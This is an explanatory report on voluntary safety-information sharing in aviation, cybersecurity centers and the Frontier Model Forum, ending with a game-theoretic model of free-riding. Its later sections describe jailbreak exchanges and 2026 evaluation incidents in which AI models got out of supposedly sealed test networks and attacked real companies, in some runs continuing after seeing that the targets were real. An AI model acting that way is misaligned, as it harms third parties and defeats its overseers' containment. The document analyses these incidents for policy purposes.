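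Publication can also discourage sharing. Todd Hauptli of the American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE) told a June 2026 hearing that other parties sometimes withhold safety information from airports because open-records laws might make it public, according to AAAE's *Hearing Report*. This is a good reason to keep pilots' reports confidential, but a much weaker reason to withhold radar-based counts of close encounters, because aircraft appear on radar whether or not their operators want to share data. The counts would not explain why two aircraft came close, so analysts would still need the pilots' reports.

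### Changes by late 2026

The FAA changed flight rules around Washington before it changed how it shares data. It restricted helicopter traffic near the airport, closed the dangerous part of Route 4 and moved other routes farther from flight paths. It also reviewed airports across the country where helicopters cross the paths of airplanes. In March 2026 it suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes around many busy airports, so controllers there must now use radar to keep them apart. Bedford said this review had revealed a "structural reliance" on visual separation where it was not safe enough. The FAA was therefore capable of this kind of study, and much of the Washington data it needed existed before the collision.

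Progress on the data recommendations was slower. In February 2026, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that the FAA was starting to evaluate its data but had not developed a simple definition of a close call, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* (2026). The Air Current reported that in May the FAA told the board it was creating new ways to share data on near midair collisions. The inspector general planned to begin the audit by September.

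The FAA said in May that it had fully addressed seven recommendations. At a Senate hearing that month, Senator Tammy Duckworth pointed out that the NTSB had signed off on only two of the agency's actions (AIN, *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do*, 2026). By mid-September, the board had rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Shepardson, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, 2026).

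The ALERT Act would require a new database of close encounters, according to Legis1 (2026). The House of Representatives passed it 396 to 10 in April 2026, after the Senate had passed a rival bill in December 2025. In September, Homendy and victims' families were still urging Congress to finish the legislation.

Some hazards at the airport also remained. In November 2026 the National Academies committee said that controllers had assigned no altitudes to helicopters during four days of operations the previous week. AIN also reported that the Army's agreement with the FAA on helicopter routes still dated from 2007 when the committee wrote its report. In its second report, the committee will examine the available records of close calls involving military aircraft.

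## How do cybersecurity sharing centers work, and what do members contribute?

Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) exist largely to pass on warnings about cyberattacks. A company can usually act on such a warning alone, whereas only the FAA could move Route 4. For example, if a bank learns that criminals are stealing passwords through a certain web address, its staff can block that address within minutes.

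The idea for sharing centers came from the US government. In May 1998 President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, a policy for protecting the systems the country depends on. As the Clinton administration (1998) explained in a white paper, officials were to encourage a center that would gather and analyze companies' information, then pass it to industry and to a threat center at the FBI. NSTAC, a committee that advised the president on telecommunications, described an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) as a private body that would also "sanitize" the information before sending it to industry.

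The government encouraged companies to form these centers but did not require them to, and progress was slow. An existing telecommunications center took on the role in early 2000. In January 2001, 19 information technology companies announced the fourth center, although the plan covered eight sectors (Nextgov, *IT firms unite to share security info*, 2001). A month later, the Congressional Research Service (2001) still listed companies' ability and willingness to share information with the government as an open issue. Their willingness remains hard to judge because most centers publish no figures on how many members contribute.

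### Who belongs to FS-ISAC

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) admits banks, credit unions, insurers, exchanges, payment companies and other financial firms. It vets applicants, and members must accept its *Operating Rules*, which took effect in 2022. FS-ISAC assigns each firm a membership tier based on its industry and its assets, revenue or assets under management. US community banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only the most critical alerts.

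RH-ISAC's *Become a Member* lists core fees for the retail and hospitality industry's center, ranging from $550 for companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue to $44,000 for those with more than $20 billion. A company with revenue of $22 billion would pay $2 per million dollars of revenue, so the fee is unlikely to keep large companies out. Because the fee depends on revenue, a member that shares nothing pays as much as an equally large member that shares every day.

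FS-ISAC keeps regulators out of its members' channels, except for authorized staff who need the information, for instance to protect a regulator's own systems. It runs a separate forum for central banks and supervisors. A bank can therefore describe an attack to its peers without also telling its examiners. ASIAS never separated industry from regulators so sharply, since FAA officials sat on its Executive Board.

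FS-ISAC has formal agreements with government agencies that defend against cyberattacks, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It gives these agencies a member's information only with that member's explicit permission, and it does not tell them which member supplied it.

### From the first victim to the other members

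Suppose an employee at a bank opens an email that appears to come from the bank's payroll provider. The attachment installs a program that contacts a web address the attackers control. The bank's security staff isolate the computer and find two indicators of compromise, technical traces that other firms can search for. These are the web address and a digital fingerprint of the attachment.

The staff enter both in SHARE, FS-ISAC's application for threat reports, with a short description of the email. No rule requires members to report attacks. Software confirms who sent the report, extracts the indicators and checks them against earlier reports and outside databases. An analyst then assesses the report and prepares an alert. FS-ISAC knows which bank sent the report, but the alert to other members omits the bank's name unless the bank has agreed to its use.

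Other members can read the alert in SHARE. Those with an automated feed also receive the indicators in a form that their security systems can use directly. A second bank searches its records for the web address. If the address is there, one of the bank's computers may already have the malicious program. If not, the bank can block the address before the email arrives. Each bank decides whether to block it.

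The first bank also decides how far the alert may travel. It does this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients with whom they may share information. These are the labels in FS-ISAC's rules:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the audience that the sender specifies |
| AMBER | Members' staff who need it, and service providers with a contractual duty to keep it confidential |
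| GREEN | Other members, peers, trusted government and infrastructure organizations, and contracted service providers, but not through public channels |
| WHITE | Anyone, subject to copyright |

If the sender chooses no label, FS-ISAC treats the information as AMBER. The second bank could then give the web address to the company that manages its firewalls, but not to a retailer that the same attackers might target next. The restriction makes the first bank more comfortable reporting, but also keeps the warning from some potential victims.

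Members agree by contract to honor the labels, even after they leave FS-ISAC. A court can still order a member to hand over a confidential report. The member should then warn FS-ISAC, if the law allows, so that FS-ISAC or the affected firms can ask the court to limit the disclosure.

### Why attack indicators suit sharing

Criminals who succeed against one bank are likely to try the same method on others, so a bank that warns its rivals may later need their warnings. It also loses little by sharing, because knowing about a malicious web address is not much of a commercial advantage.

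Indicators also become outdated quickly, since attackers can abandon one web address and register another. Suppose they send the payroll email to 200 other banks, spread evenly over 48 hours. If FS-ISAC sends its alert after four hours, about 183 banks get the alert before the email. If it sends the alert after 36 hours, only 50 do. A report may therefore lose most of its value while a bank waits for its lawyers to approve it.

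A member can share an indicator without revealing a flaw in anything it sells. A malicious email shows that criminals targeted a bank, and the bank's filters may have blocked it. By contrast, a pilot's ASAP report may describe the crew's own mistake, and an AI developer that reports a dangerous weakness in its model is disclosing a defect in its own product.

FS-ISAC also asks for more sensitive material, including data breaches, undisclosed vulnerabilities, and lessons from past incidents. A bank that reports a breach admits that its defenses failed. In the information technology companies' center, a vulnerability might be in a product that one member makes in competition with others. The fact that firms regularly share web addresses is therefore weak evidence that they would be as candid about their own failures.

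Indicators are easier to compare than most safety reports. Two banks that find the same malicious file will compute the same fingerprint for it, and software can match the two fingerprints immediately, without the recoding that pilots' reports needed.

### How unevenly members contribute

The most detailed figures on contributions come from outside the ISACs. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (2022) examined 1,908 organizations in a community using MISP, an open-source platform for exchanging threat information. About 75 percent of them shared nothing with the community as a whole, and ten organizations supplied 66.62 percent of its 39,639 entries. Those ten averaged about 2,640 entries each, compared with about 28 for each of the other 475 contributors.

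Some of the organizations that appeared to contribute nothing may not have been free-riding. They may have shared in private groups that the researchers could not observe, and a small organization may never have found anything new to report. The number of entries is a poor guide to their value, since one early warning about a new kind of attack could be more useful than a thousand routine web addresses. Some contributors uploaded many older records when they joined.

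Contributions to FS-ISAC may be spread more evenly, because it vets its members and gives them a small incentive to share. The incentive is that FS-ISAC considers members' sharing activity when choosing the regional committees that set threat levels, so it must keep some record of who contributes. Publishing how contributions are distributed among members, without naming them, would show whether a few large banks supply most of the information.

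### The government's exchange

The US government publishes fuller figures for its own voluntary exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started AIS in 2016 to meet a requirement of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. CISA, a DHS agency, runs the system, which is free for participants. Participants include federal agencies, companies, state and local governments, and ISACs. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The last column includes defensive measures as well as indicators.

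| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

In a 2024 audit, the inspector general's office drew attention to the 93 percent fall in indicators between 2020 and 2022. The auditors partly blamed CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organizations that supply data, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. FedScoop reported that CISA attributed part of the fall to a federal partner that had stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns.

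The number of indicators shared depended heavily on that partner. In 2021 the number of participants halved, but the number of indicators fell by only 18 percent. In 2022 participation fell by another 10 percent, and the number of indicators fell by 92 percent. The partner had supplied about 9 million indicators before it left, and their loss accounts for nearly all of the 2022 drop.

The recovery in 2024 also came mainly from one participant. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the federal collection. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, which suggests the annual total counts many of them twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The platform passes on data from its own customers, so many firms may be contributing through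 it, but AIS would lose all of that data if the platform left.

Between 2020 and 2024, AIS lost about 65 percent of both its federal and its non-federal participants. Commercial rivalry cannot explain the whole decline, because federal agencies do not compete for customers. A White House memorandum had also told them to take part actively. Some agencies told CISA that they were reluctant to spend staff time preparing information for others, or that they had nothing unique to offer.

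The usefulness of AIS's information was also a problem. An earlier audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the information's quality, even while participation was growing. CISA officials later said that users had more trouble picking out the indicators relevant to their industry than dealing with the number of indicators. Some users preferred data already tailored to their sector, which an ISAC such as FS-ISAC offers. AIS's decline is therefore stronger evidence against a single exchange for everyone than against sharing within an industry.

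### Does sharing stop attacks?

Official reviews have mostly measured whether sharing takes place. GAO, Congress's audit agency, concluded in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that policies and actions under the 2015 law had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) also found that sharing had improved over the previous two years. More sharing helps only if recipients can use what they get, and neither finding shows how many attacks they stopped.

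Users' opinions add little evidence. For its 2025 audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General asked 135 AIS participants for feedback and heard from 10, all private organizations. The respondents the auditors interviewed found AIS useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. AIS cost about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. The auditors recommended that CISA weigh the system's benefits against its costs, and CISA agreed. It had already stopped sharing classified indicators after deciding that they cost more than "any assumed successes warranted."

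Academic evidence is thin as well. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) observed in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* that few empirical studies had examined how effective shared threat data are against attacks. They collected about 6 million items from public sources and assessed their volume, timeliness, coverage and quality. Measures like these can show whether a warning was early and accurate enough to help, but to find out whether it did, researchers would also need to know who received it, what they did and what would have happened otherwise.

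In *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues tested more directly whether sharing turns up anything new. They tracked the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community with over 4,000 members that published a list of malicious internet domains for defenders to block. They checked whether existing abuse-detection systems had already identified each domain when the coalition listed it. Those systems had identified 58.4 percent of all the listed domains but only 25.1 percent of those related to COVID-19.

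The community therefore seems to have added most on pandemic-related domains, but these made up only 1.4 to 3.6 percent of the list. Most of the rest involved general abuse such as phishing, for which defenders already had established remedies. On a list of 10,000 domains, 140 to 360 would relate to the pandemic, and about 105 to 270 of those would be new to existing systems. The coalition did keep its false alarm rate low, which matters because wrongly blocking a domain can cut people off from a legitimate website.

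### What happened when MS-ISAC lost its federal funding

The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves US state and local governments. Federal support began in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026), and governments could join for free. In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half of MS-ISAC's budget. The remaining federal money stopped that September, when CISA's agreement with the non-profit expired, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026).

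MS-ISAC then had to charge for membership. It had 18,574 members on the day its federal funding ended, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a loss of about 70 percent, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access as a result. Kentucky left after deciding that membership was not worth the cost.

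The center's supply of data shrank much less than its membership. In June it was still collecting data from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion-detection sensors, and John Gilligan, president of the Center for Internet Security, said the information was as good as before. In *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, the non-profit called the overall effect on MS-ISAC's threat intelligence "minimal." It has an interest in reassuring paying members, but the claim is plausible if most of the members that left had mainly received warnings, as in the MISP community.

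The claim may also have come too early. In June, thousands of local governments had neither paid nor canceled, and MS-ISAC had only recently begun removing them, starting with those that used few of its services. It could lose more data as it removes the rest. The Center for Internet Security was also still subsidizing MS-ISAC, and Gilligan would not say how long that would continue.

Most of the immediate harm falls on governments that have left and no longer receive alerts. Researchers now have an unusual chance to measure the value of membership by comparing later attacks on these governments with attacks on those that stayed. The comparison would have to account for differences in wealth, because a county that cannot afford the fee probably spends less on its other defenses too.

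MS-ISAC's members are governments, so their departure is little evidence of whether rival companies will share with one another. It does show how quickly a pool can lose coverage when a government stops paying for it. In principle, the same could happen to ASIAS, which depends on FAA money, although a large airline could afford a fee more easily than a small school district.

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to restore the center's federal funding, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*. State and local governments can also use federal cybersecurity grants to pay for membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. By early November, 16 states had bought memberships that covered every level of government within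 their borders, up from 15 in June.

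## What do AI developers share through the Frontier Model Forum?

The Frontier Model Forum has far fewer members than the cybersecurity centers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's *Publications* announces no later member, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, still counted six when he testified to Congress in June 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also said the forum had put more than $10 million into AI security research and evaluations. The forum is registered as a business association under the US tax code and has a policy against lobbying.

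### The agreement of March 2025

In 2023 the founders gave the forum a mandate to set up information sharing, but the members had no agreement until March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining its scope and legal protections. During that time the forum tried smaller exchanges. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards, the forum helped notify researchers at other firms.

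All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers three categories of information and is meant to manage risks to national security and public safety, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data |
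| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or to manipulate them | Likely attackers, technical traces of attacks |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, autonomous action |

Information about threats is the easiest of these to share because, like the indicators that banks exchange, it mostly concerns outsiders rather than a firm's own defects. A report on capabilities could show competitors how far a firm has got with an unreleased model, which is among the most valuable things they could learn.

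The agreement restricts recipients to certain uses of the information, and the Frontier Model Forum listed nine in its May 2026 brief. A member may use what it learns to detect threats, train models more safely, plan for incidents, design evaluations, strengthen safeguards, do safety research, write internal safety policies, monitor for misuse, and fix weaknesses in its own systems. These limits should reassure a firm before it discloses its own flaws, but they would be hard to enforce. An engineer who learns why a rival's model fails may also learn something about how the rival trained it, and cannot forget that when working on the next product.

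The nine uses do not include warning a government or the public. The agreement may allow such warnings elsewhere, but the forum has not published its text. The forum's web page on the arrangement, *FMF Information Sharing*, links to only three publications: the original announcement, a progress update and the May brief. Outsiders know that sharing is voluntary, but they cannot tell how quickly members are expected to pass on a finding, whether the sender is named, or what happens to a member that misuses the finding. FS-ISAC publishes its operating rules, so a sharing body can disclose terms like these without exposing what its members share.

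### What the forum reports about results

By February 2026 members had shared information including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads between people might come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack. The resources include documents on how models should respond and data for testing whether they do.

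Sharing jailbreaks is useful because a firm can test another firm's examples on its own model. If 100 of a rival's 500 examples work, the firm learns of 100 weaknesses without having to find them itself. It can then train the model to refuse those requests or add a filter that catches them.

In May the forum said that the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it did not name any of the improvements. It also has not published how many reports members sent, which firms sent them, how often a firm declined to share something, or how many reports led to a change. By contrast, ASIAS has published its membership and the size of its data, and government auditors have examined both ASIAS and the US government's exchange of cyber indicators. The evidence for the forum's results comes from the forum itself, which its member firms support.

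Confidentiality justifies some of this silence, but publishing totals would reveal little confidential information. If the forum announced that its six members had sent 60 reports in a year, a member that had sent ten would learn that the other five had sent 50 between them, and nobody outside could work out any firm's share. Outsiders could still tell from the total whether members were using the agreement regularly.

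It is also unclear whether the forum pools information the way ASIAS does, which employs analysts to look for patterns across airlines. The forum describes a secure system for confidential exchange, and its members have evidently built up shared collections, but it has not said whether anyone studies all six firms' reports together.

An outside test suggests that good defenses have spread unevenly. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from the non-member xAI, could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting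 only of defenses that developers already used.

Google had been party to the agreement for 16 months by then, but Gemini 3.1's defenses still did not match those of the best models. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meserole listed Gemini 3.1 among the leading models at the start of 2026, and the two models whose defenses held were newer. Google may also have known about its peers' defenses and decided not to use them, since safeguards cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate users.

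Members have also lacked a shared public measure of how serious a jailbreak is. One firm may call a jailbreak severe because it unlocks dangerous advice, while another calls the same one minor because it takes an expert days to set up. In November 2026 the forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks based on the capability an attacker gains, how widely they work and how easy they are to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The system resembles the one security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft scale, developed with the partners in its cyberdefense program.

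A shared severity scale might also help people outside the firms. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, describes labs that listen to researchers' reports but dispute how serious the flaws are and set their own timetables for fixes. Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, so a weakness that an outsider finds in another Forum member's model may never enter the exchange.

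### Developers outside the agreement

xAI is the most prominent US developer outside the forum. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have published and updated fuller safety frameworks. The French developer Mistral and the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are also outside the forum. Several of these companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

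These absences matter more for dangers that a single model is enough to create. A person who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will give it. If the six members all block a jailbreak and xAI does not, that person can use Grok, so the public may gain very little even though the members' models are safer. By contrast, an airline that learns from ASIAS how to avoid unstable approaches protects its own passengers, whatever its competitors do.

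In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to pilot information sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to build further channels with governments and others as needed. It also planned to pass on tools that are too sensitive to publish. In May it was still working on the expansion, and it has not announced that any outside company has taken part.

Adding xAI would mostly require its agreement. Chinese developers would be much harder to include. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what firms may share under export control and antitrust law, and some of the forum's members now see Chinese developers as a threat they should share information about.

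### Sharing to stop model copying

*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Government, April 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to detect what they call adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. It has many ordinary uses, but the companies call it adversarial when someone does it on a large scale and in breach of the teacher's terms of service. Bloomberg's account relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

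Pooling suits this problem because an operator whose accounts Anthropic has closed can open new ones at OpenAI, where the early questions may look harmless. If Anthropic shares the traces that linked the old accounts, OpenAI can find the new ones before the operator has collected much.

The companies had been making a public case against distillation for some weeks. OpenAI raised the issue in a letter to a congressional committee on February 12, the same day Google published a report on it. Anthropic raised it publicly on February 23, the same day the Frontier Model Forum issued a brief on adversarial distillation.

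Meserole told Congress in June that distillation is a safety risk because it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. A student model might therefore help with cyberattacks that the teacher would refuse to assist. If the student's developer releases it openly, criminals can use it without anyone monitoring them. Foreign governments could also gain abilities that they would otherwise have had to develop. Meserole overstated the case when he said that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective without action on distillation. A water company that fixes its software is better protected regardless of who trained the attacker's model.

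The companies also have a commercial reason to act, because a competitor that copies a model avoids much of the cost of developing it and can charge less than the original developer.

A developer's commercial interests can differ from the public's interest in safety. If a Chinese developer copied only a model's skill at translation and kept every safeguard, the original developer could still lose as much business, but the danger to the public would be slight and customers might get cheaper translation. A copied model that had learned to design dangerous viruses would be alarming even if it never took a customer. Sharing aimed at public safety would therefore concentrate on which abilities the suspicious accounts were trying to extract. Bloomberg described the target as attempts that break the companies' terms of service, which covers both cases.

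The effort probably protects both the public and the firms, but the benefit to the firms is easier to see. It is also weak evidence that the firms are candid, since none of them has to admit a mistake.

It is not publicly known whether this sharing takes place under the 2025 agreement. The forum's published descriptions of the three categories do not mention distillation, although accounts that evade a ban might count as unauthorized access. The agreement can be used only for safety and security matters, so if the companies are using it, they are treating the copying of their products as such a matter. The boundary between safety and business therefore matters to antitrust authorities, and Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

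### Testing one another's models

Some of the most candid sharing has happened outside the forum. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts.

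In this arrangement, each firm looked for flaws in the other's models, so neither had to decide which of its own flaws to disclose. Each firm also used the same tests on both companies' models, which made the results easier to compare than two separate self-assessments would have been. Both firms published their findings, so researchers and officials could read them.

The exercise was voluntary and covered models already on sale, so the tests came too late to stop a release. Extending the method to all six members would require 30 one-way tests, since each firm would test the five others, and each new generation of models would require another round.

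### The 2026 testing incidents

The clearest public case for AI developers pooling safety information began with tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. In these tests, a model tries to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers. Developers often switch off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability, and the test network is supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

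On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of the network containing them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Each company had evidence from its own side of the attack, but a channel open only to developers would have excluded Hugging Face, the victim.

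Other developers then found incidents of their own. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the blog of Willison (2026), a programmer who has kept a log of these cases.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the Anthropic incidents |
| May | Google's model enters three companies' systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
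| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three incidents |
| July 25–28 | Models act against real people and organizations in UK government tests |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies its testing contractor and the affected organizations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| August 5 | Meta confirms an incident |
| September 18 | Google confirms its incidents |

The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents all occurred in tests involving Irregular, a company that builds and runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. OpenAI disclosed another incident involving Irregular in August. At Anthropic and Meta, a configuration error had left tests that were meant to be sealed connected to the internet. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during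 testing* (2026). In its review, Irregular acknowledged that it had "unintentionally" given models internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

Four of the forum's six members had therefore used the same contractor and had similar problems. Each firm had reason to treat its own case as a one-off accident, but anyone who could see all four would have suspected the contractor's test environment.

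The incidents were also rare enough that a single firm might not have had any. Anthropic found three in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a firm that had made 10,000 similar runs would have had only a 19 percent chance of at least one incident. This estimate is rough because the risk depended on which test a firm was running, and four of the six runs behind Anthropic's incidents involved the same target.

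### What an early warning would have had to contain

To help Google or Meta, Anthropic would have had to name Irregular and identify the faulty environment in its private message, not just report that a model had behaved unexpectedly in a test, because the other firms' tests might have had the same fault. It would also have had to explain that machines described as sealed could reach the internet, and how to check for this. With the dates, the other firms would have known which old records to search.

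The warning should also have described what the model did. Anthropic's instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it treated real companies as part of the exercise, and in some runs it continued after seeing evidence that they were real. A firm that knew this could have searched its records for the same mistake and rewritten its instructions to say which systems were off limits. The warning should also have advised recipients to stop similar tests until they had checked the network, and to contact any organization whose systems a model had entered.

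Little of this is commercially sensitive. The warning could have omitted the victims' names, the model's test scores and how the model got in. But it would have had to identify the contractor, Irregular, which would make it difficult to keep the sender anonymous. Irregular has a limited number of customers, and a recipient could probably guess which one had sent the warning.

The agreement seems to allow such a warning, although it fits the categories awkwardly. The model's behavior falls under capabilities of concern, which include offensive cyberattacks and autonomous action. But the most useful fact to share was that a contractor's network was badly configured, which is neither a flaw in a model nor an attack on one. Recipients could have acted on it, since the agreement lets them use shared information for evaluations and to address security gaps in their own systems.

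Another firm that acted on the warning could have learned in perhaps a day or two whether it had the same problem. Anthropic began its search on a Thursday, stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by Friday.

But a firm can share only what it has noticed. Anthropic's earliest incidents took place in April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the open connection until July. If Anthropic had spotted the first incident within days and told the other members, Google might have avoided its incidents in May. No sharing agreement could have made up for this monitoring failure.

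### Was a warning sent?

Nothing public shows that any firm sent a private warning through the forum. Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21, and its account mentions no private message and no role for the forum. Anthropic started searching two days after the disclosure, so if OpenAI had warned it earlier, Anthropic apparently did not act on the warning. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing details publicly.

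Exchanges under the agreement are confidential, so a warning could have gone out without becoming public. Google knew about its incidents in July, and may have learned of them from Irregular, another developer or its own records. If the forum's channel had helped, the forum would have had good reason to say so, even without naming anyone, but none of the publications on its list discusses the incidents.

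Publicity did work. News that OpenAI's models had escaped prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, even though OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown software flaw and the cause in Anthropic's tests was an open connection. A public statement also reaches contractors, governments and developers outside the forum. It tends to be slower than a confidential notice, because a company wants to be sure of its facts and inform the victims first. Anthropic published six days after identifying the incidents, but could have sent a confidential notice on the first day.

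The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran its tests during those six days. Between July 25 and 28, across 122 attempts at two challenges, the institute found 19 instances in which models took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it directed at real people. As far as the institute knows, nobody was harmed. Most of the instances involved Claude Mythos 5, one of the three models in the incidents that Anthropic had identified on July 24.

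A warning about Irregular's network would not have helped the institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access. A warning about how readily the model treated real systems as part of an exercise might have led the institute to restrict that access or watch the runs more closely. But the institute is not a member of the forum, so it would not have received the warning under the agreement. Anthropic could have warned the institute directly, but the company's July account does not mention any such warning.

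Google's incidents show how much discretion a voluntary system gives firms. According to Willison, Google chose not to disclose them until the Wall Street Journal asked in September, reasoning that its model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. That is a poor reason to keep the incidents from other developers, though it may justify not alarming the public. Other developers could not assume that their own models would stop, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had not.

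Some cases became public only because outsiders investigated. In September, independent researchers reported an incident from May that OpenAI had not disclosed, in which its agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

As its main remedy, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit by contract to a set of practices, including confirming before each evaluation that the network is sealed and monitoring the model in real time. This may spread a fix faster than the forum can, since a contractor that improves its test environment for one customer will probably use the improvement for its other customers too. The approach works only for problems that involve a shared supplier.

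In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations for evaluations of frontier models. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a new industry body to set standards for reporting safety incidents, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which cites a report in The Information. The body would be separate from the forum and have no government oversight. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, but had not said what powers it would have over a member that decided an incident was too minor to mention, as Google did in July.

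## Why do firms free-ride, and what has stopped them?

A firm that decides an incident is too minor to report can still use the reports of other members of its pool. If every member withholds its reports, the pool stays empty and they all lose. A firm may free-ride without bad intentions, simply because its staff have more pressing work. Firms can sometimes overcome the problem by themselves, under conditions that a simple game-theoretic model describes.

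### A game with six firms

Suppose that six firms form a pool and that each has one safety finding per quarter. Sharing a finding costs the firm 5, mostly in staff time, and gives each of the other five firms 3. One firm's payoff for the quarter is then:

| | It shares | It withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The other five share | 5 × 3 − 5 = 10 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| The other five withhold | −5 | 0 |

In both rows, a firm gets 5 more by withholding than by sharing. So if the game lasts only one quarter, every firm withholds and gets 0, although each would have gained 10 if all had shared.

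A lasting pool gives firms a reason to share, because a firm that withholds its findings now may lose access to the others' findings later. Suppose that all sharing ends for good once the members discover that a firm is withholding. Let q be the chance per quarter that they discover this, and let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of receiving 1 next quarter.

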